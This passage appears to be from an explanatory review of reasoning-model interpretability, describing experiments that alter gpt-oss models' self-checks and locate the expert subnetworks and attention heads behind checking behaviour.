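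The experiments focused on strategic planning, where the model often checks its own work. The researchers either corrected a mistaken check or corrupted a correct one. These changes affected the accuracy of the final solution, so the content of a check matters, and a wrong check can do harm. This fits the page-numbering problem, where rechecking a digit the model had already counted correctly made its wrong answer more likely.

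They then looked for the source of the checks inside the network. The gpt-oss models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A small set of experts strongly affected whether the model checked its work, and the researchers could induce checking by combining those experts' outputs. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, used a similar approach on a model trained only to play Countdown. That training made the model's traces very regular, which helped the researchers attribute its checks to particular weights and a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens.

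These experiments provide the most direct links so far between a recognisable step in a trace and the underlying computation. They concern checking, the easiest stage to define because a check is either right or wrong. Restructuring is harder to isolate. Since the gpt-oss models rarely failed the Tower of Hanoi task, the experiments are better evidence of how a model keeps a solution correct than of how it escapes from an impasse.
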